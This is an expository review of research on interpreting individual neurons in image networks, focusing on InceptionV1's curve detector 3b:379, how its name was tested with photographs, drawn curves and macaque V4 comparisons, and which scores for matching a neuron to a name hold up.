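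Such an orderly decline is not guaranteed. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people the nine images that activated a channel most and the nine that activated it least, then asked which of two further images activated it more. When those two images also came from the extremes, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of their nine networks with images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. Accuracy had already fallen sharply at the 99th percentile. The channels people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

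Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, as it does for 3b:379. This suggests that the strongest images don't form a separate group, so people were probably not learning about one kind of behaviour and answering questions about another. They had to guess what the channel responded to from 18 images, so their failures could reflect a bad guess as well as an inconsistent channel. Either way, a name based on top-activating examples may be of little use one percentile further down. To guard against this, Gorton divided the range between zero and a feature's highest activation into ten equal intervals and picked examples at random from each.

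### Why a clock excites a curve detector

An activation is one number for a whole patch, so arranging images by activation doesn't show which part of each image was responsible. To find out whether 3b:379 responds to clocks themselves or to the curves in them, the team used attribution, which divides a neuron's response among the neurons that feed into it. The pre-activation is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, 3a, plus a constant, so each neuron in 3a contributes its activation multiplied by its weight. Researchers disagree about how to do attribution across many layers, but there is little disagreement about how to do it for a weighted sum, because the contributions and the constant add up exactly to the total.

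Suppose that four neurons in 3a respond to a picture of a clock. One responds to the curved rim with an activation of 50 and has a weight of 3, so it contributes 50 × 3 = 150. Another responds to the numerals with an activation of 80, but its weight is zero, so it contributes nothing. A third responds to the small marks around the rim and contributes 40 × 0.5 = 20. The last responds to a curve that faces the other way and contributes 20 × (−2) = −40. The rim neuron contributes the most, but ranking the neurons by activation alone would put the numeral neuron first.

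A real list of products is too long to read, so the team had the optimiser construct a picture that excites the neurons in 3a in proportion to their contributions. They ignored whether each contribution was positive or negative, so the picture includes shapes that inhibited 3b:379 as well as shapes that excited it. The pictures for the strongest images showed curves, and the team concluded that the clocks excited the neuron because of their curved outlines.

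Clocks may still activate curve detectors slightly more than other round objects do. Feature visualisations of these neurons contain short lines at right angles to the curve, a weak preference that the team called combing. They considered several explanations without clearly favouring any. One was that curves in the modern world often come with such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks on the rim of a clock. If so, the marks on a clock may add slightly to the neuron's response to the curve.

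### Eight hundred images labelled blind

The team then compared the neuron's responses with a person's judgement. They divided the range of activation into bands 100 wide and picked the same number of images at random from each. One of the authors sorted the images, more than 800 in all, without seeing the activations. There were four classes:

- Curve: a curve with a similar orientation to the one in the neuron's feature visualisation, which crosses most of the width of the image.
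- Imperfect curve: a similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as being too flat, slightly rotated or interrupted by an angle.
- Unrelated: no curve.
- Opposing curve: a curve more than 45 degrees away from the one in the feature visualisation.

Hiding the activations was important because so many images are borderline. A labeller who knew that a borderline image had activated the neuron might lean towards "curve", which would make the labels match the activations more closely than the images justify.

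The team's four classes of images separated clearly by activation. Images that activated the neuron strongly almost always showed curves, but many that activated it less strongly had neither of the labels that fit its name.

### Giving each band its proper weight

Drawing the same number of images from each band uses a labeller's time efficiently. If the team had picked 800 images at random, only about 90 would have activated the neuron, and perhaps one would have come from the strongest 1% of its activations. But the bands are not equally common in ImageNet, so adding up the labels without weighting them by how common each band is misrepresents how the neuron usually behaves.

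An imaginary neuron is silent on 90% of inputs, and its activation is 10 on 9% and 100 on the remaining 1%. A researcher labels 100 images from each level.

| Activation | Share of all inputs | Images labelled "curve" | Curves at this level, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2 of 100 | 1.80% |
| 10 | 9% | 20 of 100 | 1.80% |
| 100 | 1% | 95 of 100 | 0.95% |

Pooling the labels gives the wrong selectivity and sensitivity, because the strong level makes up a third of the sample but only a hundredth of the dataset. In the pooled sample, 115 of the 200 images that activate the neuron show curves, a selectivity of 57.5%, and the neuron responds to 115 of the 117 images that show curves, a sensitivity of 98%. The researcher corrects these figures by multiplying the share of curves at each level by how common that level is in the dataset, as in the last column. Inputs that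 show curves and activate the neuron then make up 2.75% of the dataset. Since 10% of all inputs activate the neuron, selectivity is 27.5%. Since 4.55% of all inputs show curves, sensitivity is about 60%.

When the OpenAI team made the same correction, strong activations were so rare that they disappeared from the chart. Most of the images that activate 3b:379 do so weakly, and those images are much less reliably curves. Worse, most of the images that the labeller called curves appeared to be in the range where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. The imaginary neuron has the same problem, because only about a fifth of all curves excite it strongly, even though 95% of its strong activations are curves.

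The team attributed this at least partly to labelling mistakes and to the rarity of clear curves. Each label in the silent band represents a huge number of inputs, so a few doubtful labels can change the result greatly. In the table, the neuron's true sensitivity would be 100% if both of the silent images labelled "curve" were errors, but 38% if the labeller had found five such images instead of two.

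For this reason the team did not publish a precision-recall curve, the standard chart of how a detector's selectivity (precision) and sensitivity (recall) change as the researcher raises the minimum activation that counts as a response. Their concern was reasonable, because the chart would mostly have shown the quality of the labels. But without it, the study had no measurement of sensitivity on photographs. The team could have reduced the problem by labelling many more images from the silent band and having a second person check every curve found there.

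### Counting strong activations for more

The team also questioned weighting activations by how often they occur. A barely active neuron has little effect on the next layer, and a silent one has none. They proposed weighting each activation level by its contribution to the expected value, calculated by multiplying the activation by its probability.

For the imaginary neuron, the weaker level contributes 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 to the expected value and the stronger level contributes 100 × 0.01 = 1.0. Strong activations are only 10% of its firings but supply 53% of the total of 1.9. Under this weighting, curves account for 59% of the neuron's output, compared with 27.5% when every firing counts equally.

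For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together make up 55% of the expected value. The team considered this figure conservative because strong activations may matter even more than their size suggests. Immediately after layer 3b, InceptionV1 applies max pooling, which passes on only the highest activation in each small neighbourhood.

A figure of 55% may seem low for a neuron whose strong responses are almost always curves. The exponential distribution accounts for some of this. If activations above zero follow it exactly, the strongest fraction q of firings supplies this share of the expected value:

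q × (1 + ln(1/q))

The strongest 1% of firings contribute under 6% of the expected value, and the strongest 10% contribute 33%. So even with the new weighting, the clearest curves contribute little, and most of the expected value comes from moderate activations, where curves have defects and a labeller is more likely to hesitate.

The 55% is a weighted measure of selectivity, and it addresses only half of the awkward finding. It shows that weak responses to other things matter less than their number suggests, but it can't show whether the neuron misses curves, because an input that leaves the neuron silent adds nothing to the expected value. In the imaginary example, the 59% would be the same whether the silent level contained no curves or only curves. Showing that 3b:379 responds to most curves in its orientation requires other evidence, which the team looked for using their drawn curves.

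### One labeller, with a second look

The remaining 45% of the expected value comes from images that the labeller called unrelated or opposing. The team attributed it to labelling errors and to noisy images that cause the neuron to misfire. As evidence of labelling errors, they noted that attribution pictures revealed faint curves in many of the images labelled unrelated. The labeller had also reported an afterimage effect that made it hard to tell a faint curve from an illusion after looking at hundreds of curves. The team suggested that 3b:379 is better than a person at detecting curves in these cases.

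This may well be true, but it weakens the test. Researchers hid the activations to get a judgement that did not depend on the neuron. If they then use the neuron's own attribution to overrule that judgement, an image can hardly count against the name, because a person who sees no curve is assumed to have missed it.

The attribution pictures also can't independently establish whether a photograph contains a curve. They show the outputs of 3a multiplied by the weights of 3b:379, so if those weights pick out pieces of a curve, the picture will tend to contain them for any image that activates the neuron. Such a picture is good evidence of how the neuron arrived at its response, but judging whether the photograph contains a curve requires a person to look at it again without knowing how the neuron responded. A fairer second look would have included images from every activation band, including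 those that didn't activate the neuron, so that corrections could count against the neuron as well as in its favour. The team describe a second look only at images that activated it.

Having only one labeller also means that nobody can say how often two people would have agreed, and the rate might be low for borderline classes such as "imperfect curve". Zimmermann and colleagues, by contrast, had 30 people judge each channel. The labeller was also an author who knew the hypothesis, and two of the four classes were defined by their similarity to the neuron's feature visualisation. Blinding prevents an author from favouring particular images because of their activations, but the author could still define a curve too broadly. The "imperfect curve" class, which is included in the 55%, leaves plenty of room for this.

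These problems don't cast doubt on the main result. The labeller couldn't see the activations, so wishful thinking couldn't have produced the clean separation between classes. An overly generous standard would also have found more curves in images that didn't activate the neuron, which would have made the neuron look worse. The labels do leave it uncertain how much of the weak firing is a response to curves.

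Cammarata, Goh and colleagues later found support for the team's reading of the weak responses in *Curve Circuits* (2021). They worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 detects curves, then built a small network by hand on the same principles. Across a range of radii and orientations, their artificial curve neurons responded to drawn curves much as the natural ones did. A hidden second purpose is therefore less likely, since a design intended only to detect curves reproduces much of the neurons' behaviour. The match was approximate, though, and because the comparison used drawn curves, it doesn't show what else in a photograph might excite the natural neurons.

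### Removing a channel to measure its influence

An activation's contribution to the expected value is an estimate of how much it matters to the network. Removing the neuron and seeing what changes is a more direct test. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested ResNet-50 this way, setting its channels to zero one at a time and running ImageNet's 50,000 validation images through the network each time.

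For each image x, they defined the impact of a channel as

I(x) = ½ × [(c − c′)/C − (L − L′)/T]

Here c is 1 if the complete network labels the image correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and c′ is defined the same way for the network without the channel. L and L′ are the corresponding losses, a measure of error that depends on how confident the network was in the right label. C is the number of images the complete network labels correctly, and T is its total loss over all images. A positive impact means the channel helped.

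Oikarinen and Weng then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the channel. Their measure, Top Impact, adds up the size of the impact over a chosen fraction of top-ranked images and divides it by the total over all images. If every image had an impact of the same size, the top 10% would have a Top Impact of 10%.

| Images included, from the most activating down | Average over all layers | Layer 2 | Layer 4 |
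|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.11% | 0.32% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 0.57% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% | 4.2% | 13.6% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% | 16.5% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% | 62.1% | 84.6% |

The 15 most strongly activating images have between eight and nine times the average impact, which is consistent with the OpenAI team's view that strong activations deserve extra weight. But because they are so few, together they account for only about 0.25% of the total impact. Oikarinen and Weng point out that one popular automatic naming method uses 15 images per neuron and another uses 100. Names based on so few images leave about 98% or more of a channel's effect unexamined.

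The concentration is much weaker in the earlier layers. In layer 2 of ResNet-50, which has a 28 by 28 grid of positions like layer 3b of InceptionV1, the top tenth of images accounts for only a sixth of the impact. If the curve channels behave similarly, the weak responses that the OpenAI labeller found hard to classify are a substantial part of what these channels do.

The comparison is inexact because Oikarinen and Weng ranked images by a channel's average activation over all positions. A photograph with one sharp curve on a plain background would have a low average for a curve channel, even though the neuron at the curve fired strongly. Some of the impact they attribute to weakly activating images may therefore come from strong activations in a small part of the picture. They also ignored the sign of each impact, so the totals include both images where the channel made the answer worse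 and images where it made the answer better.

Two channels in layer 4 respond to different things at high and low activations. Channel 140 responds mostly to birds at every level, but the kind of bird varies, so a name based on its top images would be too narrow. Channel 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones. A person who saw only its top images would call it a snow detector and not know that it also responds to animals.

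Channel 136 has the kind of second function that the purity claim rules out for 3b:379. The OpenAI team found nothing similar among the weaker responses of 3b:379 and concluded that any second function would have to be rare. Their sample supports this conclusion for functions as common as channel 136's response to dogs. But it contained little more than 800 images, spread over every level of activation, so they would probably have missed a function that accounts for one firing in a thousand.

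## Drawn stimuli with known properties

To find out which curves neuron 3b:379 misses, a researcher needs many curves with known properties. ImageNet is a poor source because clear curves are rare in photographs, and it has labels for objects such as huskies but none for the orientation or radius of a curve. A researcher could measure a curve by hand, but couldn't then bend it slightly while leaving the rest of the photograph alone. A program can draw as many curves as the researcher wants. Nobody has to label them because the researcher chooses their properties, and the researcher can change a curve slightly while keeping the rest of the image the same.

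The OpenAI team borrowed this approach from physiologists who had looked for curve-detecting cells in the brain. Much of that work concerns area V4, which lies between the primary visual cortex and the inferotemporal cortex.

### Curves in area V4

In *Shape Representation in Area V4*, Pasupathy and Connor (2001) made 366 images by joining sharp points, outward curves and inward curves into closed outlines. The shapes included teardrops, crescents, triangles and stars, most of them at several rotations. They showed two macaques each image for half a second while recording from single cells. For most cells, they showed the whole set five times, which took at least 23 minutes of steady viewing per cell.

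Each of the 109 cells responded to a wide variety of shapes. One cell responded strongly to some crescents, triangles, teardrops and four-pointed stars, so the name of a whole shape would not have described what it responded to. These shapes all had a sharp point at the lower left.

To describe such a cell, Pasupathy and Connor gave each boundary piece two numbers. Its curvature c runs from −1 for a sharp inward angle, through 0 for a straight edge, to 1 for a sharp outward point. Its position θ is its angle around the centre of the shape, with 0° at the right and 90° at the top. The predicted response to a shape is

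r = max { k × exp[−(c − m)² / 2s²] × exp[−(θ − t)² / 2u²] }

where the maximum is over all the pieces of the shape. Here m and t are the curvature and position that excite the cell most, s and u measure how quickly the response falls away from them, and k is the strongest response. So the piece that best matches the cell's preference determines the prediction, and the rest of the shape has no effect.

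For the cell just described, m was 1.0, s was 0.42, t was about 230° and u was about 27°. A shape with a sharp point at 225° should therefore produce 98% of the strongest response. If a medium curve with c = 0.75 replaces the point, the prediction drops to 82%. If the boundary bends slightly inwards at 225° and all the points are on the opposite side, the prediction drops to about 3%.

The correlation between these predictions and the cell's responses was 0.70, compared with 0.25 for a model based on the orientation of edges. The fit was worse for most cells. The median correlation was 0.46, or 0.57 when the model also included the curvature of the neighbouring pieces, so even the fuller model explained only about a third of the variation in a typical cell's responses. Some of the rest was noise, because Pasupathy and Connor showed each cell each shape only a few times. When they fitted the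 fuller model to two-thirds of the shapes and used it to predict responses to the others, the median correlation was 0.48, so the descriptions did apply to new shapes.

They also checked whether the cells were responding to anything that touched one sensitive spot. For 33 cells, they moved a shape with the critical piece and a shape without it to several places in the visual field. The shape with the critical piece always produced the strongest response.

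The 109 cells are not a fair sample of V4. Pasupathy and Connor isolated 409 cells and often passed over those that seemed sensitive only to the orientation of a bar. Their results show that cells with this kind of curvature tuning exist, but not how common they are.

### The same shapes shown to AlexNet

In 2018, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair repeated the experiment on AlexNet in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*. They drew 362 of these images in white on black and recorded the responses of 22,096 units. They measured each channel at the centre of the image and counted its values before and after steps such as the ReLU as separate units.

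Although AlexNet had learned only from photographs, the shapes produced about as wide a range of responses as photographs did in the convolutional layers, and a third to a half as wide a range in the last three layers. Thirteen percent of the units responded to none of the shapes. Pospisil and colleagues left out units that responded to far fewer shapes than V4 cells do, then fitted Pasupathy and Connor's two-number model to the rest.

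The model fitted many units well. From the second layer onwards, the median correlation was somewhat higher than for the V4 cells, although the cells had the higher correlation once Pospisil and colleagues corrected for noise in the recordings. When they shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations fell below 0.07, so the model could not fit arbitrary responses. But when they gave the network random weights instead of trained ones, 14% of units still had correlations above 0.5, so a correlation of 0.5 is weak evidence that a unit has learned to respond to curvature.

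A model can also fit a unit's responses well at the centre of the image and still misdescribe what the unit responds to. The responses of unit 113 in the second layer had a correlation of 0.78 with a model that described it as responding to sharp points at the upper left. When Pospisil and colleagues moved all the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded at 87% of its maximum strength overall, but to different shapes, and the correlation with its original responses was close to zero. Among 50,000 photographs, the ones that excited the unit most contained lines at a particular angle. The unit had responded to shapes with a point at the upper left because they happened to place a long edge at that angle in the right spot.

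Units in the later layers kept their preferences much better when the shapes moved. An anonymous reviewer did not find this surprising, because a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position. Pospisil and colleagues replied that the network with random weights has the same design, but its units rarely kept their preferences as well.

In the middle layers, photographs often supported the description based on shapes. One unit responded to the rounded lower edges of light objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolves' ears and church steeples. In the final layer, where each unit corresponds to one ImageNet label, the ten units that behaved most like V4 cells included those for red wolves and ping-pong balls. But on average, these ten responded more than eight times as strongly to their best photographs as to their best shapes. They responded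 partly to shape, but a description based on the drawings alone would have left out most of what excited them.

### A grid of drawn curves

The OpenAI team plotted the results from their rotated photographs as a joint tuning curve, on which each neuron has a bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation. The bump is partly due to the team choosing photographs that strongly activated the neuron, since any change to such a photograph will usually lower the activation. The rise in the neighbouring neuron's response is better evidence, because the team didn't choose the photographs to activate that neuron.

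Rotating a photograph changes the orientation of its curve but not its radius. So the team wrote a program that draws a curve with any chosen orientation and radius. They drew curves over a fine grid of the two properties and ran each drawing through the network. They then plotted the activations of a neuron such as 3b:379 as a heatmap, with orientation on the horizontal axis and radius on the vertical axis. Each point represents one drawing, and its colour shows the activation.

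The strongest responses, up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average activation on ImageNet, came from curves with roughly the orientation and curvature in its feature visualisation. These drawings contain no clocks, plates or wheels, so a curve alone is enough to excite the neuron very strongly. They therefore support the causality claim more directly than the attribution pictures do. In the final layer of AlexNet, by contrast, simple shapes excited the units only weakly.

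The high activations on the heatmap form a triangle, narrow at the top where the curves are nearly straight and wide at the bottom where they are tight. The triangle widens because a tighter arc of the same length contains a wider range of orientations, so a researcher can rotate it further before no part of it matches the orientation the neuron responds to. An arc 60 pixels long turns through about 14 degrees if its radius is 240 pixels, 57 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels, and 115 degrees if its radius is 30 pixels. A complete circle contains every orientation, so rotating it makes no difference.

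The team also varied properties that should not matter if the neurons are curve detectors. They drew curves as outlines and as the edges of filled shapes, and they changed the colours. The neurons responded to curves in all these forms, which supports the claim that they detect curves in general. The invariance is incomplete, however, as Olah and colleagues note that the neurons respond slightly more when the two sides of a curve have different colours.

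### Thin streaks in the heatmap

The triangle has thin streaks where a tiny change in orientation or curvature moves the activation by several standard deviations. A person can barely tell the two drawings apart. The team concluded that curve detectors are fragile, and they found the same problem in the edge detectors of the network's second layer.

The streaks make individual drawings unreliable. If a researcher draws one curve every ten degrees and the neuron barely responds to one of them, the cause could be the curve's orientation or a streak. Averaging over several almost identical curves at each orientation would help to tell these apart. The figure of 24 standard deviations needs similar caution because it is the highest value on a fine grid, and the highest value is the one most likely to come from a streak.

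The name "curve" still fits despite this fragility, because the responses broadly follow orientation and curvature. But the team varied only two properties of images that have thousands of pixels, and they expected that changing pixels individually would reveal worse failures.

### From angles to curves

Every image in the grid contains a curve, so the grid can't rule out a broader description of what the neurons respond to. The most obvious one is "anything with the right orientation". The neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and even respond partly to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations. The team explained the response to straight edges by treating them as the limiting case of a curve whose radius keeps growing, but the same response could also be evidence for the broader description.

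To test whether the neuron responds only to orientation, the team drew angles, each made of two straight sides that meet at a corner. If so, an angle with one correctly oriented side should excite the neuron about as much as an arc. On the heatmap, the angles produced two thin lines of activation instead of a filled triangle. Each line marks the drawings in which one side of the angle ran in the same direction as part of the preferred curve. Activation was highest where the two lines met, where the whole angle most resembled that curve.

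The team then rounded off the corner in steps until the angle became a smooth arc. The strongest activation rose with each step, and the space between the two lines gradually filled in to form the triangle. The neuron therefore responds more to a curve than to the straight pieces that approximate it, which is evidence against the rival name. A blunt corner still produces part of the response, so "curve" has no sharp boundary for this neuron. The team acknowledged that they could not draw every possible shape, and angles are only one alternative.

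Some V4 cells also distinguish curves from corners. *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* reports separate clusters of cells for each in awake macaques. In tests with segments of hexagons, the two kinds of cell differed mainly in how smooth a stimulus they preferred. A stimulus set containing only curves would not reveal this difference.

### The whole family on one plot

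A heatmap for each neuron takes up a lot of space, so the team devised a more compact plot, the radial tuning curve. Direction from the centre shows the orientation of the drawn curve, and distance shows the neuron's activation. A neuron that responds to a single range of orientations appears as one petal, and all ten curve detectors fit on the same plot.

This makes weaker second responses easy to see, whereas top-activating photographs would probably never show them. Two layers before 3b, the early curve detectors have a large petal and a small one on the opposite side, for curves rotated by 180 degrees. The team called these weaker responses echoes. The curve detectors in 3a still have them, but those in 3b do not.

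If no neuron in the family detects an orientation, that direction has no petal. Drawn curves are particularly useful for finding these gaps because a complete set includes every orientation, while a collection of photographs sorted by neuron contains nothing for the orientations that no neuron detects.

In 2024, Gorton used the same drawings and plots to show that curve features filled several of these gaps. The sparse autoencoder for layer 3b had eight times as many features as the neurons it described, and it was trained on 5 billion activations, with extra weight on image positions that produced strong ones. Some of its other features closely matched the known curve neurons. Because the test was the same, Gorton could compare neurons and features directly. Gorton showed only examples of the features and did not try to measure how completely they covered the circle.

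Gorton also found that a popular copy of InceptionV1 for newer software handled one normalisation step slightly differently, which significantly changed how the network behaved. Gorton corrected this before running the tests. Laboratories comparing results on a neuron such as 3b:379 should therefore check that they have the same network. Running a fixed set of drawn curves through both copies would be a quick way to do this.

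The hand-built curve neurons in *Curve Circuits* (2021) responded to the same drawings in roughly the same way as the natural ones. According to *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020), the rebuilt version has hundreds of neurons across five layers, and a small Python program set all the weights.

### Images from a generator

Drawing works well for curves because two numbers describe most of what matters about them. Dogs' heads are much harder to draw. Olah and colleagues suggest testing a dog head detector with a three-dimensional computer model seen from different angles. The researcher can then control the viewpoint, but someone has to build a model for every kind of object.

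An image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, is a more flexible compromise. A small change in the numbers usually produces a small change in the picture, so a researcher can vary the image in controlled steps, as with drawings, while keeping much of the detail of a photograph. But the numbers rarely correspond to nameable properties, and a step in one direction might change the colour, pose and background together.

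In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), Wang and Ponce used two image generators to study visual cells in macaques. BigGAN produces realistic pictures of objects from 256 numbers. DeePSim uses 4,096 numbers and produces textures and fragments that seldom look like whole objects. As in the face-cell experiments with evolved images, firing rates guided the search for images that made the cells respond more strongly, but Wang and Ponce ran two searches in parallel, one with each generator.

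At one recording site in the inferotemporal cortex, the BigGAN search produced a bird-like creature on grass, and the DeePSim search produced a brown curved surface. Both images evoked about the same firing rate. They share a curved edge, which forms the bird's neck in the first image, but someone who had seen only that image might have concluded that the site responds to birds. Wang and Ponce concluded that cells generally respond to local features of this sort. Their statistical evidence is weaker than the example suggests. For each image, they estimated a map of which parts drove the response, and the median correlation between the two maps from the same site was only 0.13, compared with almost zero for maps from different sites.

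Each generator's success also depended on the brain area. With BigGAN, the search raised the firing rate in none of 10 experiments in the primary visual cortex, 20 of 38 in V4 and 65 of 106 in the inferotemporal cortex. With DeePSim, it did so in all 10, 37 of 38 and 67 of 106. In artificial networks, unlike in the inferotemporal cortex, DeePSim's images gave higher activations than BigGAN's in every layer that Wang and Ponce tested, even the final layer, which classifies objects. A researcher who used only BigGAN to study an artificial neuron would probably underestimate how strongly it can respond, and might conclude that it responds best to an object when a texture excites it more.

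Wang and Ponce then mapped the cells' responses around the image where a BigGAN search had ended. If z is the list of numbers for that image, G is the generator and v is a direction in which to change the numbers, the tuning curve is

r(α) = f(G(z + αv))

where f is the cell's firing rate and α is the size of the step. They followed 10 to 20 directions in each of 55 experiments, and the cells' responses changed reliably along 445 of the 1,088 directions they analysed.

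| How much the search had raised the firing rate | Directions with a reliable change | Bell-shaped curve | Steady rise or fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly | 342 | 52% | 12% |
| Weakly | 103 | 25% | 36% |

The remaining curves fitted neither description. Wang and Ponce explain the difference by comparing it to walking on a hill. Every direction leads down from the summit, but on the slope one way leads up and the other leads down. The shape of a tuning curve therefore depends on where the researcher starts. Other physiologists had found that face cells respond more and more strongly as a face changes in one direction. A bell-shaped curve could produce the same result if the faces they showed covered only one side of the peak.

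The OpenAI team's heatmap has less of this problem because it covers a wide range of orientations and radii, and so shows both the peak and the slopes around it. But it covers only two properties, while the generators vary hundreds or thousands of numbers at once.

### Tests with inputs and tests with weights

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors, one of which is how the neurons respond to drawn curves. They regard the list as a toolkit for testing other neurons too.

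| Evidence | What the researcher does | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Optimises an image to activate the neuron | Inputs |
| Dataset examples | Looks at photographs that activate it strongly or moderately | Inputs |
| Synthetic examples | Draws curves with chosen properties | Inputs |
| Joint tuning | Rotates photographs and records the whole family | Inputs |
| Feature implementation | Works out how earlier neurons combine to produce the response | Weights |
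| Feature use | Checks what later neurons do with the activation | Weights |
| Handwritten circuits | Sets the weights by hand and compares the result | Weights, then inputs |

Testing a neuron with inputs shows how it responds, and reading its weights can explain why. The weights from an early curve detector in 3a to a full one in 3b form a five-by-five grid. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve. So the neuron in 3b becomes active when small curved pieces lie end to end along that curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve, which explains why photographs of opposing curves pushed 3b:379 so far below zero.

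The weights leading out of the curve detectors are also consistent with their name. The neurons in the next layer that rely on them respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces. This is weaker evidence about what activates a curve detector, since a later neuron could use its response to curves and cancel out its response to something else.

The handwritten circuit omits many of the original network's small weights. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the large weights of a second cause of activation, but they did not know what many of the small ones do.

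## Scoring the match between a neuron and its name

Because the OpenAI team was studying one neuron closely, they could use heatmaps and bands of photographs to show how 3b:379 behaves. Researchers comparing several possible names for a neuron, or checking thousands of neurons, need a single number for each neuron-name pair. They have proposed many such scores, but on some of the most popular ones, clearly wrong names get perfect marks.

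### From two lists to one number

Nearly all the scores are calculated from two lists. A researcher runs a probing dataset of n inputs through the network and records the neuron's activation on each as a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The second list, y = (y₁, …, yₙ), contains labels, where yᵢ is 1 if input i shows the named feature and 0 if it doesn't. The labels can come from a person, an existing dataset or another AI model. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng showed that 19 earlier studies, whose methods look very different, each calculated some function of a and y.

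The simplest scores need a cut-off, above which the neuron counts as active. Let A be the number of inputs that activate the neuron, Y the number that show the feature, and B the number that do both. Then:

selectivity = B / A

sensitivity = B / Y

intersection over union = B / (A + Y − B)

F1 = 2B / (A + Y)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and show the feature, divided by the number that do at least one of these. F1 is the harmonic mean of selectivity and sensitivity, an average that is low if either of them is low. The two scores always rank names in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

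Correlation needs no cut-off because it uses the activations themselves:

r = (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − ā)(yᵢ − ȳ) / (σ(a) × σ(y))

Here ā and ȳ are the averages of the two lists, and σ(a) and σ(y) are their standard deviations. The result is 1 if the activation rises and falls exactly in step with the label, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

The area under the precision-recall curve is most useful when the labels are degrees of confidence, such as the share of raters who saw the feature. The researcher first counts the feature as present only where confidence is highest and calculates selectivity and sensitivity, then repeats the calculation at lower and lower thresholds. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, and the area under the curve is 1 if every active input has a more confident label than every inactive one.

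Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate the one-sided scores with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary "pets" neuron is active on the first three, so its list is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

| Name | Labels | Selectivity | Sensitivity | Intersection over union | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
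| Cat | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Pet | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | undefined |

If a neuron responds to a dog and a cat but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo, a researcher who looks only at the active inputs will give the label "animal" a perfect score, because the dog and the cat are both animals. Measuring only sensitivity, the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron, gives "dog" a perfect score because the cat isn't counted. Intersection over union divides the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the label by the number that do at least one of these. It picks out "pet" because either kind of error makes the denominator larger than the numerator. The correlation between the neuron's activation and the label "animal" is undefined because every input is an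 animal.

### Two meanings of precision and recall

Most papers call the two one-sided scores precision and recall, but they differ on which score gets which name. The terms come from classifier testing, where precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct and recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds. If the neuron is the classifier and the label is the truth, as in the chart that the OpenAI team decided not to publish, precision is selectivity and recall is sensitivity. If the name is the classifier and the neuron's activity is the truth, the terms are reversed. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng use this second convention, so their "recall" is selectivity. They point out that a 2015 study called the same measurement precision.

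*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also uses the second convention, in discussing a language model feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The name "stop" covers every case that activates the feature, so it has good recall, but it also covers many that don't, so it has poor precision. Under the first convention, the same name has good precision and poor recall. In a 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI used a similar example and added a name that is too narrow, "stop" only after "don't". The narrow name reverses the two scores.

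"Purity" also has two meanings. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) uses it for a description that covers only things the feature responds to, which corresponds to sensitivity. The OpenAI team's claim of purity was that 3b:379 responds only to curves, which corresponds to selectivity. A reader comparing two papers has to check the denominator of each score.

### Deleting and adding labels

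Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned the pets example into two general tests of a score. Both start with a name that fits the neuron well and alter its labels in a way that should lower a sound score. In the missing labels test, they delete each true label with probability one half, which imitates a name that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add false labels at random until the number of labels has about doubled, which imitates a name that is too broad.

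They ran the tests on real units in eight settings, including image classifiers and two sizes of the language model GPT-2, and on simulated neurons that matched their labels perfectly. A fall counted only if it was larger than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in every test. Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, intersection over union and F1. For some of the scores, the table gives the average share of real units for which the score fell.

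| Score | True labels deleted | False labels added | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | 99% | 0% | No |
| Sensitivity | 46% | 100% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| Area under the ROC curve, name as predictor | 95% | 59% | No |
| Area under the ROC curve, neuron as predictor | 53% | 100% | No |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | No |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | No |
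| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |

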